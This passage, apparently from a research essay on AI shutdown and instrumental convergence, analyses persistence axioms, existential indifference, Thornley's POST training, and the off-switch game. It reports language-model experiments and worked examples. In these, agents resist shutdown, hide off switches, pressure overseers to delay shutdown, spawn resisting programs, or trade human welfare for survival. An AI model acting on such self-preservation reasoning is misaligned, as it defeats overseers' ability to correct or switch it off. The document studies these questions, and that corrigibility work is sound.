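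Thorstad makes a related point about swapping rewards. In his example, he can help an old woman across the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that Thorstad has the values he does. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more dangerous either. Counting goals is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got them, but an AI's developers know something about that.

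### How far power can predict behaviour

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence argument. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and has zero probability of making the agent indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

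He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose that an agent chooses between two options, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as power. The scale is:

- weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one;
- strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher option;
- absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher option with probability 1.

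Each condition has to hold for every distribution of the permitted kind.

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. With some idealisation, survival always gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. This makes survival at least strictly convergent.

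The calendar example shows when self-preservation is absolutely convergent. Suppose shutdown leaves the calendar sorted by urgency, and the program's preferences depend only on the layout. If it stays on, it can pick any of the three layouts. A program that prefers sorting by urgency is indifferent between staying on and shutting down, and a program that prefers another layout stays on. If each layout is equally likely to be the favorite, and an indifferent program tosses a coin, the program stays on five times in six. Now suppose shutdown gives each layout a one in three chance. The program can raise the chance of its favorite layout by staying on, so it always has a reason to do so. It would even accept a small risk of something worse to stay on.

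This is the best reply to Gallow, and it depends on whether the two options can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney allows that they can, but Gallow's worlds include every choice the agent makes. Refusing a shutdown order and then doing nothing therefore differs from obeying it, and Sia might dislike having refused. Tarsney suggests that a random agent is as likely to be attracted to gaining power as averse to it. If so, these preferences would roughly cancel out and power would keep its advantage. That seems right for an agent nobody knows anything about, but it is less convincing for an AI assistant whose developers have tried to train it to accept correction.

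Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, can expect 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

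Real shutdown decisions can involve similar trade-offs. If the calendar program complies, its owner may restart it next month with access to her work email. If it refuses, it keeps running, but she takes away the access it already has. Some outcomes of complying are therefore unavailable if the program refuses, so the simple argument for survival no longer applies.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Absolute power includes every other set of options, so no agent that maximises expected utility would do better without it, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects the convergence argument to be of relatively little use for predicting agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and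 seeking power carries great risks. It would be more useful for predicting a superintelligence that could realistically take control. Even then, gaining power needn't mean taking it from others. If several friends share a taste in pizza and any of them would give way to the others, each can decide what the group eats. The danger arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Keeping a goal and staying alive

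An agent and its goal can each survive without the other, so an argument for preserving one needn't be an argument for preserving the other. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and become someone who will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes by her present standards, while changing them leads to a single third outcome. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, she does better to keep her desires two times in three. This could also lead her to resist shutdown if she expected people to use it to change her desires.

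Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day, she no longer wants a blue wall and stops painting, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. By their argument, she is never instrumentally irrational.

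Critics in online discussions of the paper replied that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They hold that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critics answered that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to a goal it has now, whatever it wants later.

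Another reply was that the argument fits only very short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day in either of two ways, one of which will change its goal overnight to baking cakes. If it counts only today's paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either way. If it judges both days by its current goal, it expects 20 paperclips if it keeps that goal and 10 if it doesn't, so it keeps the goal. Southan answered that short-sightedness was irrelevant and that the real dispute was about what it means to have a goal.

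The critics seem to be right about goals that concern the future. If someone wants the wall to be blue on Tuesday, whether that goal is met doesn't depend on what she wants when Tuesday comes. The argument they criticize would also prove too much. A deleted program has no goals either, so by the same reasoning a robot sent for coffee could walk in front of a bus without being irrational. Southan and colleagues confine their conclusion to goals, but it isn't obvious why the argument should stop there.

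Even if instrumental rationality doesn't forbid agents from abandoning their goals, it doesn't follow that they will. An AI that judges all future outcomes by its present utility function will normally protect that function, whether or not rationality requires it to. A persistence axiom adds nothing to this protection, because a program that lets its owner retrain it to sell advertising can still affect the future, and so still satisfies the axiom.

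### A drive that might not have arisen

The sceptics show that the convergence argument needs further assumptions about AI agents' goals and circumstances to establish that they will resist shutdown. None of them shows that agents will accept it. Designers considering a persistence axiom have reason to be cautious, because the more the sceptics are right, the more the axiom changes agents' behaviour.

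Suppose 1,000 systems each have to choose whether to allow or block a final shutdown, and an axiom forbids them to allow it. If 99 per cent would have blocked the shutdown anyway, the axiom changes the behaviour of 10 systems. If Gallow's even odds apply, it changes the behaviour of about 500 systems that would otherwise have let people switch them off.

The axiom would also fill the gap that Thorstad finds in the convergence argument. A designer who adds survival to an agent's goals, as a constraint that nothing can outweigh, decides both what the goals contain and which one counts most, and both decisions favour resisting shutdown. Without the axiom, the calendar program would have taken its owner's urgent request as a reason to stop. With it, the program would have to refuse if it expected her never to switch it on again.

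## The opposite proposal: agents with no stake in their own survival

An agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake has one less reason to stop people switching it off. Some researchers therefore want the reverse of a persistence axiom: an agent that works well while it is on and is indifferent to being switched off. If the instrumental convergence argument is right, the designer also has to deal with survival's usefulness for the agent's other goals.

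### Existential indifference

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) argues that self-preservation is the root of misalignment. Work on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, usually tries to make a system defer to people even if it would rather survive. Mao would prefer to build a system that has no wish to survive. He models this on the state of mind of suicidal people, who no longer treat their own future as something to secure. Mao wants to copy this indifference without the suffering, and doesn't endorse suicide.

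Let G(s) measure how far the agent's final goal is achieved in a state of the world s, and let U(s) be the agent's utility. Take any two states s and s′ that differ only in whether the agent is running. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Being on is then worth exactly what it adds to the goal. Suppose the calendar program's goal is orderly weeks, and there will be 100 if the program is on and 40 if it is off. Being on should be worth 60 to it. If it valued being on at 65, the extra 5 would be a value placed on survival itself, which the definition rules out.

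This requirement excludes less than it seems to. Omohundro's chess robot satisfies the equation automatically because it values only good chess, and the calendar program, though indifferent to its own survival, still has a reason to stay on that is worth 60 weeks.

Mao recognises the problem and adds a Truncated Self-Reference Constraint. The agent may work out which actions best serve its goal, but "I continue to exist" can't be a variable in its plans. It can judge a proposed replacement by what the replacement would do for the calendar, but it can't treat its own running as a resource to protect. Mao stresses that this is a limit on planning rather than a preference, which a strong enough reason could outweigh. The agent can't weigh its continued existence against anything because its planner has no way to represent it.

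The weakness, as Mao points out, is that a capable optimiser may bring survival back under another description, such as "task continuity", "resource availability" or "operational integrity". The calendar program could plan to keep "the scheduling service" available all year, and the best plan might be to stop its owner deleting the program. No step in that plan refers to the program's own existence. This could happen even if the program isn't trying to get round the rule, because it only has to search for plans that work, using whatever variables it has left.

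Mao suggests that a better constraint would forbid any variable that depends on whether the agent is running, whatever the variable is called. That seems far too broad. The program's goal, the number of orderly weeks, also depends on whether the program is running, so the program could no longer think about its goal. A narrower rule would have to pick out the variables that matter only because they keep the agent going, and nobody has said how to do that. Mao calls this an open problem, along with whether the constraint would still hold after an agent modifies itself.

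In Mao's own example, an AI whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge has been running for five years. It supports a handover to a more capable successor, but it may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, because staying on serves its goal better. To judge this, the AI appears to need the comparison that the constraint rules out. If it can resist in such cases, people could count on switching it off only when it agreed with them.

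Mao's proposed changes to training may be more useful than the constraint. One would limit rewards to single episodes, so that the agent gains nothing by lasting into the next. Another would reward the agent for helping with its own replacement. So far the experiments have examined only how models write. After further training on 500 synthetic examples, a model's writing moved in the intended direction on all five of Mao's measures. Mao didn't test whether the trained model would accept a shutdown, and acknowledges that a system might learn to write calmly about its own end and still prefer to avoid it.

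### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences and leaves its planning alone. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, define it, an agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if:

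- it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Lacking a preference is different from valuing two things equally. If the calendar program valued a one-week life and a two-week life equally, making one more day of the longer life orderly would lead it to prefer that life and give it a reason to resist an early shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's earlier proposal prevents this by adding a correction to the utility function that always makes shutting down worth as much as staying on. POST needs no such correction, because the agent has no preference between the two lengths and keeps choosing between them at random, however much better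 or worse either life becomes.

This may sound alarming if one of the options is to resist shutdown, because the agent might pick it at random. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between lives of known length. Resistance might fail, and an agent that allows shutdown might find that nobody presses the button. The argument then runs:

1. Every option leaves some chance of every length.
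2. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths.
3. An agent with no preference between some outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely than another.
4. Therefore the agent won't pay to make a longer life more likely than a shorter one.

Thornley calls this conclusion Neutrality. The third step is a plausible assumption about competent agents. For example, someone who doesn't care whether they win a mug or an umbrella in a raffle won't pay the organiser to make the mug more likely.

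Suppose the calendar program's owner will switch it off after either one week or two, and that it prefers more orderly days to fewer. It can allow the shutdown, or spend a day's effort hiding the off switch from her:

| | Off after one week | Off after two weeks | Expected orderly days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 5 days (90% chance) | 10 days (10% chance) | 5.5 |
| Resist | 4 days (10% chance) | 9 days (90% chance) | 8.5 |

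A program that maximised the expected number of orderly days would resist shutdown, but only because resisting makes a longer life more likely. A neutral program gives that likelihood no weight and compares the options only within each column. Whichever week it is shut down, it has one more orderly day if it didn't spend time on the switch, so it allows the shutdown.

Sometimes one option is better in one column and worse in another. Spending part of the first week writing a tool to sort invitations might give the program 4 orderly days if it shut down after one week and 12 if it shut down after two, compared with 5 and 10 for carrying on as usual. Thornley handles such cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the utilities across the possible lengths and ignores their probabilities. Writing the tool scores 4 + 12 = 16 and carrying on as usual scores 5 +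 10 = 15, so the program writes the tool. Designers can also train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others. The resulting agent plans as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shut down.

The argument depends on resistance using up resources that the agent could put towards its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time and energy. An exception would be if an agent built a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. He suggests having several off switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

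An agent might also create other programs that resist shutdown on its behalf. In an online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent this. The defender replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide the programs it made, so people would probably notice them.

Neutrality also removes a reason to help with shutdown. Soares and colleagues' original definition of corrigibility, which Thorstad lists in full, includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons. Repairing a shutdown button takes effort and makes an early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent won't do it unless its other preferences give it a reason.

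### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection is that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. In his example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. It has two moves before shutdown, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained to satisfy POST picks each length about half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer life would bring. If the short life brings 2 coins and the long one 100, the agent averages 51, while an agent trained in the usual way collects 100. With two equally likely lengths, the loss can never exceed half the coins, but with ten it could reach 90 per cent.

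A defender can reply that the agent in this example knows how long each life will be. Outside such puzzles, it would follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing at random.

Thorstad's other comparison is harder to answer. He describes a man who reasons that he would be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent reasons the same way about shutdown. Suppose the calendar program could gain half an orderly day by reading its owner's private messages without permission, whichever week she switches it off. Reading them would raise the chance that she switches it off after one week from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The neutral program reads the messages, and the expected number of orderly days falls from 9.95 to 5.55.

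Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless like this, but replies that they also let people switch them off and retrain them, so a designer can correct the fault and try again. That is a good answer when the damage is small or reversible, but retraining the program doesn't make the messages private again.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function designed to produce POST. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and earns less whenever it repeats a length it has already chosen. It can't remember its earlier plays, so it can't simply take turns between the lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random. On the i-th play, a coin of value c earns

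λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier plays in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total value of coins it could collect in a life of that length.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer life, since the best short life and the best long life both score 1 before the discount. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that collects everything it can on its second play earns about 0.95 if it repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches. If it chose the same length every time, it would earn about 0.2 on the 32nd play. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

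Their experiment used simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues later trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents learned to vary the length, and collected about three quarters of the coins available in whichever length they chose. They scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on this measure than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The result doesn't answer Thorstad, because the score doesn't count the extra coins a longer life would have brought.

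The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports experiments with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: the best and worst short trajectories, and the best and worst long ones. The researchers tested the models on 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task. Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent, and Llama's from 78.9 to 50.2 per cent. Both models almost always took the better of the two options at the length they chose.

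This shows that the models learned POST, at least on multiple-choice questions. Another 500 prompts tested whether they had also become neutral, which the training hadn't directly taught them. Each prompt let the model make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible length, as hiding the off switch does in the calendar example.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
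|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying, before training | 62% | 42% |
| Average probability of paying, after training | 30% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before | 59% | 53% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, after | 0.6% | 0% |

The drop is in the direction Thornley's argument predicts, and greater randomness alone doesn't explain it, since that would have moved Llama's 42 per cent up towards 50. But a neutral agent never pays, and these models still do quite often. With a 23 per cent chance each time, a model facing ten such choices independently would have about a 93 per cent chance of paying at least once. A developer could almost eliminate the problem on these prompts by making the model always take its most likely option, but the model would then no longer choose at random between lengths, and so would no longer satisfy POST.

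Llama may also have learned a cruder rule than neutrality, something closer to "leave shutdown alone". In a control test, influencing the time of shutdown gave a better score for every length, so a neutral agent would have done it, but the trained Llama was reluctant. The cruder rule could well be safer than neutrality, though it isn't what the theory describes. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to delay shutdown 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after.

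These experiments tested small models on questions about scores in imaginary tasks, and the models themselves were not about to be shut down. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers in more realistic settings. Their main reason for preferring POST to good values is that it is simpler and so easier to train reliably, which they acknowledge is still a hypothesis.

### Uncertain agents and agents that want to stop

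*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) instead describes a robot that has a stake in staying on whenever its work helps people, but is uncertain about what people want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and stops only harmful actions, letting the person decide is worth 7 on average, so the robot does best to leave the person in control of the off switch.

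The main objection is that this incentive fades as the robot becomes more confident. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) draws on Stuart Russell's point that a system certain of its goal has no incentive to accept people's corrections. Human error weakens the incentive further. With the stakes above, the robot gains by waiting only if the person is less likely to make the wrong decision than the robot is to be wrong about the action. A robot that is 70 per cent sure will defer to anyone who errs less than 30 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. The robot therefore has the least reason to let people switch it off when it is very confident and mistaken, which is when they most need to do so.

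Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further than indifference in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), proposing to give an AI the final goal of being shut down. People would get useful work out of it by making the work a means to being shut down. If something goes wrong with such an AI, it should try to shut down, which is much better than trying to take over.

It is hard to get an agent to do anything else if its goal is to be shut down. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* described a similar agent, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent of this kind will shut down immediately if it can. A calendar program with this goal would switch itself off before moving any appointments. Its owner could keep control of the switch and promise to press it once her week was in order, but the program might then delete all her appointments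 to get her to press it sooner.

### Would an indifferent agent be too fragile?

Defenders of persistence can object that an agent with no stake in its survival will be easy to break. It may not charge its battery, back up its memory or protect itself from an attacker. This matters most for robots like those of Christov-Moore and colleagues, which have to maintain themselves. Chin similarly argues that a software agent is useless for a long project if it gives up at the first setback.

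The usual reply is that an agent can withstand faults without resisting an authorised shutdown. Chin argues that designers should build agents that still persist through setbacks but don't treat human intervention as another obstacle.

POST offers a way to draw this distinction, because a shutdown ends a trajectory and a breakdown doesn't. If a lorry wrecks a delivery robot, the robot's trajectory continues but it makes no more deliveries. Suppose the robot makes 9 deliveries in a day if it drives carefully. If it drives carelessly it can make 10, but half the time a lorry wrecks it after 5, so it averages 7.5. The robot does better to drive carefully even if it gives no weight to when people will shut it down. Thornley argues that neutral agents would therefore still try to avoid being incapacitated in other ways.

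This works only if training distinguishes breakdowns from shutdowns. If every training run ended as soon as the robot broke down, a breakdown would look just like a shutdown, and the robot might learn to be neutral about lorries as well.

Some of the robustness can also come from outside the agent. Companies that run websites commonly use a separate supervisor program to restart any program that crashes. This works even if the crashed program has no goal of surviving, and a person who wants that program off for good can turn off the supervisor too.

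An attacker who uses the real off switch is a harder case. If a thief steals the owner's password and sends the calendar program a real shutdown command, a neutral program won't give up anything to prevent it. Shutting down a calendar program does little harm, but shutting down an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators could kill people. The hospital could protect its patients with better passwords and backup machines that its staff control. It could instead let the AI decide which shutdown orders are legitimate, but an AI that had a reason to stay on could refuse a legitimate order by classifying it as an attack.

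## How much a persistence axiom rules out

A persistence axiom rules out very few goals, because almost any goal, including turning as much of the universe as possible into paperclips, has a version that satisfies it. The axiom can still change an agent's behaviour a great deal, depending on how much weight survival gets relative to everything else and how long the agent has to survive.

### Giving any goal a version that persists

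Take any utility function U that gives each complete future a value between 0 and 1. Call the agent lost if it has become permanently irrelevant. Now subtract a penalty K from the value of every future in which the agent is lost, and leave the other values alone:

- U*(future) = U(future) if the agent survives;
- U*(future) = U(future) − K if the agent is lost.

If K is greater than 1, every future in which the agent survives ranks above every future in which it is lost. The futures in which it survives keep their original order.

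An agent that maximises the expected value of U* also satisfies the usable form of the axiom, which keeps the risk of loss below a tolerance δ, if K is large enough. Suppose that δ is 0.1 per cent, the safest available plan carries a risk of 0.05 per cent, and K is 2,000. Switching to the safest plan from one with a risk above 0.1 per cent would lower the expected value of U by at most 1, because U runs from 0 to 1, but it would lower the expected penalty by more than 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1. The agent therefore never picks a plan with a risk above 0.1 per cent. In general, its risk never exceeds the lowest available risk by more than 1/K.

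This argument assumes that the agent finds the best plan, that every future clearly counts as either survival or loss, and that at least one plan has a risk below δ. It also assumes that U is bounded. If every paperclip were worth 1 without limit, the agent would take a 10 per cent risk of loss for a billion extra paperclips, despite the penalty of 2,000. A designer could avoid this by scoring n paperclips as n/(n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. The agent would still prefer more paperclips, but it would be less willing to risk loss for enormous numbers of them.

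A paperclip maximiser therefore satisfies the axiom. With the penalty added, it still prefers a future with two billion paperclips and no people to one with a billion paperclips and eight billion people, if it survives in both. The penalty does stop it from melting itself down for wire, which it might eventually have done otherwise. An agent devoted to human welfare satisfies the axiom in the same way, as does one devoted to human misery.

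Bostrom allowed for exclusions of roughly this kind when he stated the orthogonality thesis. He noted that a clever mind that badly wanted to become stupid might soon stop being clever, and he counted this among the "weak constraints" on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. An urgent desire to be switched off for good is a similar case. The construction shows that persistent agents with terrible goals are possible, but not how often training would produce them.

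### The share of goals that the axiom excludes

The simplest case of the convergence argument assigns independent random values to one shutdown state and n alternatives. Staying on is then best with probability n/(n + 1). If the axiom excludes the goals for which shutdown is best, it excludes 1/(n + 1) of the goals in this case.

We can also measure this share in bits. Excluding half of all goals gives one bit of information about an agent's goal, and excluding a share of 1/(n + 1) gives log₂((n + 1)/n) bits. Identifying the agent's favorite end state takes log₂(n + 1) bits.

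| Ways to stay on (n) | Share of goals excluded | Information from the axiom | Information needed to identify the favourite end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.415 bits | 2 bits |
| 99 | 1% | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits |

The same fraction appears in the model of trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). When an agent in that model faces a new situation, at least n of the goals that fit its training favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, so the axiom could exclude at most 1/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training.

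In this model, a state counts towards n if the agent can keep returning to it and gives later visits enough weight. If the agent can stay in a state after reaching it, the state counts when it is up to 22 steps away at a discount rate of 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at 0.99. The axiom therefore excludes less when the agent is more far-sighted. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training, and they would like future work to relax these assumptions.

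A stricter axiom excludes a much larger share of goals without further restricting what a surviving agent wants. The calendar program can rank Off and its three layouts in 24 ways, and Off comes first in six of them. An axiom that requires Off to come last excludes 18 rankings, which amounts to two bits of information, but the remaining six include every possible order of the three layouts. With 99 layouts, the stricter axiom would exclude 99 per cent of rankings and still allow every order of the layouts.

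If the sceptics of instrumental convergence are right, shutdown is best for more goals, so the axiom excludes more of them. With Gallow's even odds, it would exclude the half of all goals for which shutdown is best, which amounts to one bit of information.

Some of these goals are well worth excluding. A guided missile that aims to destroy itself along with a power station would violate the axiom, as would a calendar program that prefers to be replaced by a better scheduler and an assistant that wants to shut down permanently when its owner asks.

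The remaining agents are safer only if the axiom removes a larger proportion of the harmful systems than of the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible systems have harmful goals. Final shutdown best satisfies the goals of 5 of these and of 270 of the other 900, many of which care about what people ask them to do. The axiom removes all 275 and leaves 95 harmful systems among 725, so the harmful share rises from 10 to 13 per cent.

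### How much survival should count

The size of the penalty K presents designers with a dilemma. An agent will give up its whole task, worth 1, for any cut in its risk of loss greater than 1/K:

| Penalty for being lost | Cut in risk that is worth the whole task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percentage points |
| 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If the penalty is small, the axiom rules out little. With a penalty of 0.2, the calendar program would still let itself be permanently replaced by any successor that improved the calendar by more than 0.2. If the penalty is a million, the program would let the whole calendar fall into disorder if checking its backups again cut its risk of being lost by slightly more than one in a million. It would also give up the calendar for a slightly better than one-in-a-million chance of escaping a permanent shutdown.

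A large survival penalty can also outweigh concern for people. Suppose the program counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000, a thousand times the value of its task. With a survival penalty of a million, it would still disempower humanity if doing so cut its risk of not surviving by more than 0.1 percentage points. Thorstad calls misalignment "rapid swamping" when a feasible gain on some other goal can outweigh the disvalue of human disempowerment. He doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect AI developers' ordinary mistakes to produce such extreme misalignment. A designer who added a large survival penalty would be creating it deliberately.

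Giving survival absolute priority restricts an agent's behaviour further, to self-protection, because its other goals then only break ties between equally risky options. Such ties are rare, since even moving a dentist appointment causes a little wear on a disk. The calendar program would tidy the calendar only as far as this made its owner less likely to delete it, and a paperclip maximiser in the same position would do much the same.

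The agent might not keep its original task. Bostrom points out that an agent has reason to discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. A program that used its calendar goal only to break ties could delete the goal and use the memory for another backup.

A tolerance avoids most of this, because the agent can pursue its task once its risk is below δ. This seems the most sensible form of the axiom, but it leaves a paperclip maximiser as free to make paperclips as the calendar program is to arrange meetings.

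### What it takes to survive for ever

If an agent's hazard is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, its chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If no single hazard is 1, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. This is because 1 − h is close to e^(−h) when h is small, so the product behaves like e raised to minus the sum. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) applies the condition to copies of an individual. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies a continuous version to human civilisation.

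| Yearly hazards | Sum | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | Infinite | 36.6% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Infinite | 1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.645 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 98% | 98% |

A yearly hazard can fall towards zero too slowly to leave a positive chance of surviving forever. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N years is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses infinitely small numbers to give surviving forever a chance above zero in this case, but that chance is smaller than any positive ordinary fraction.

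An agent that needs some chance of lasting for ever therefore has to keep lowering its hazard, and can't just reach a good level of security and stay there. An axiom with a finite horizon is much less demanding. A tolerance of 1 per cent over any period of 100 years allows a constant hazard of about 0.01 per cent a year, so an agent could meet it by maintaining the protection it already has.

Backup copies lower the hazard, and an agent needs surprisingly few of them. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that an agent can have a chance of surviving for ever even when its number of copies grows only with the logarithm of time, provided that the copies fail independently and the agent replaces those it loses. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and the agent starts with one copy and adds another in year 5, year 25, year 125 and so on. Its chance of surviving for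 ever is about 44 per cent, and it needs only nine copies after a million years.

But copies don't help against a danger that destroys all of them at once. Eubanks points out that any constant chance of such a disaster, however small, reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect these shared dangers to be the main threat in practice, and mention that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists.

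People who can delete every copy are a shared danger too. If the chance that they will do so is a constant 1 in 10,000 a year, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and no chance of lasting for ever. To have any chance of lasting for ever, it must keep making deletion less likely. It could become so useful that nobody wants to delete it, or take away people's ability to delete it. Eubanks argues that a single system that can't rely on copies must keep getting better at predicting its surroundings, and that learning to control them is a good way to predict them.

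All this security might use up a growing share of the agent's resources. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, better technology makes a civilisation both richer and more dangerous, and the civilisation can make itself safer by consuming less. The yearly hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that the civilisation keeps after giving up the rest for safety. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 2, then x has to halve each time A doubles for the hazard to halve. Consumption, which equals Ax, then stays the same, so all the new wealth goes on safety. After three such doublings, starting from x = 1, the civilisation is giving up 87.5 per cent of what it could consume.

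An AI that had to keep halving its hazard under similar conditions would always have a use for more resources, but whether it would take them from people is less certain. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

### If survival depends on other people

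Defenders of a persistence axiom can accept that a paperclip maximiser satisfies it and still argue that the maximiser would be safe. The penalty doesn't change how an agent ranks the futures in which it survives, but facts about the world determine which futures those are. If a paperclip maximiser couldn't survive without people, it would have to keep them alive to persist, even though it still cared only about paperclips.

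This is the defenders' best reply, and it's possible to say how much protection it offers. Let q be the probability that the agent is lost if it destroys humanity. The probability that it destroys humanity and is lost as a result is q times the probability that it destroys humanity. The axiom keeps the total risk of loss below δ, so

P(the agent destroys humanity) ≤ δ/q.

If the tolerance is 0.1 per cent and q is 90 per cent, the agent can accept at most a 0.11 per cent chance of destroying humanity. With the same tolerance, the limit rises to 10 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and there is no limit if q is 0.1 per cent or less.

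The reply therefore needs the empirical premise that destroying people would endanger the agent far more than leaving them alone, and that this will remain true as the agent becomes more capable. The agent also has to know this. *Vector Milagro*, an online proposal, stipulates that the AI's viability and that of complex living systems are the same, which amounts to setting q at 1. An agent that estimated q from the evidence might get a much lower figure.

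Christov-Moore and colleagues give some reasons to expect a high figure. They argue that a physical agent depends on the condition of its environment, whereas a disembodied optimiser has no comparable stake in the world. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible damage to become cautious about drastic actions in general. But an action that is irreversible for people may not be irreversible for the agent. Human extinction would reduce the agent's options only if it needed people or could do more with their help.

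*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) makes a more concrete case for dependence. An AI needs processors, electricity and a worldwide supply chain that it can't fully see or understand, so it could accidentally destroy something it needs. Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, reports that getting a robot to reliably reseat an optical cable is very hard. Humans can do this and thousands of other jobs on about 90 watts, and they repair themselves. He concludes that looking after the other agents around it may be the AI's least risky strategy.

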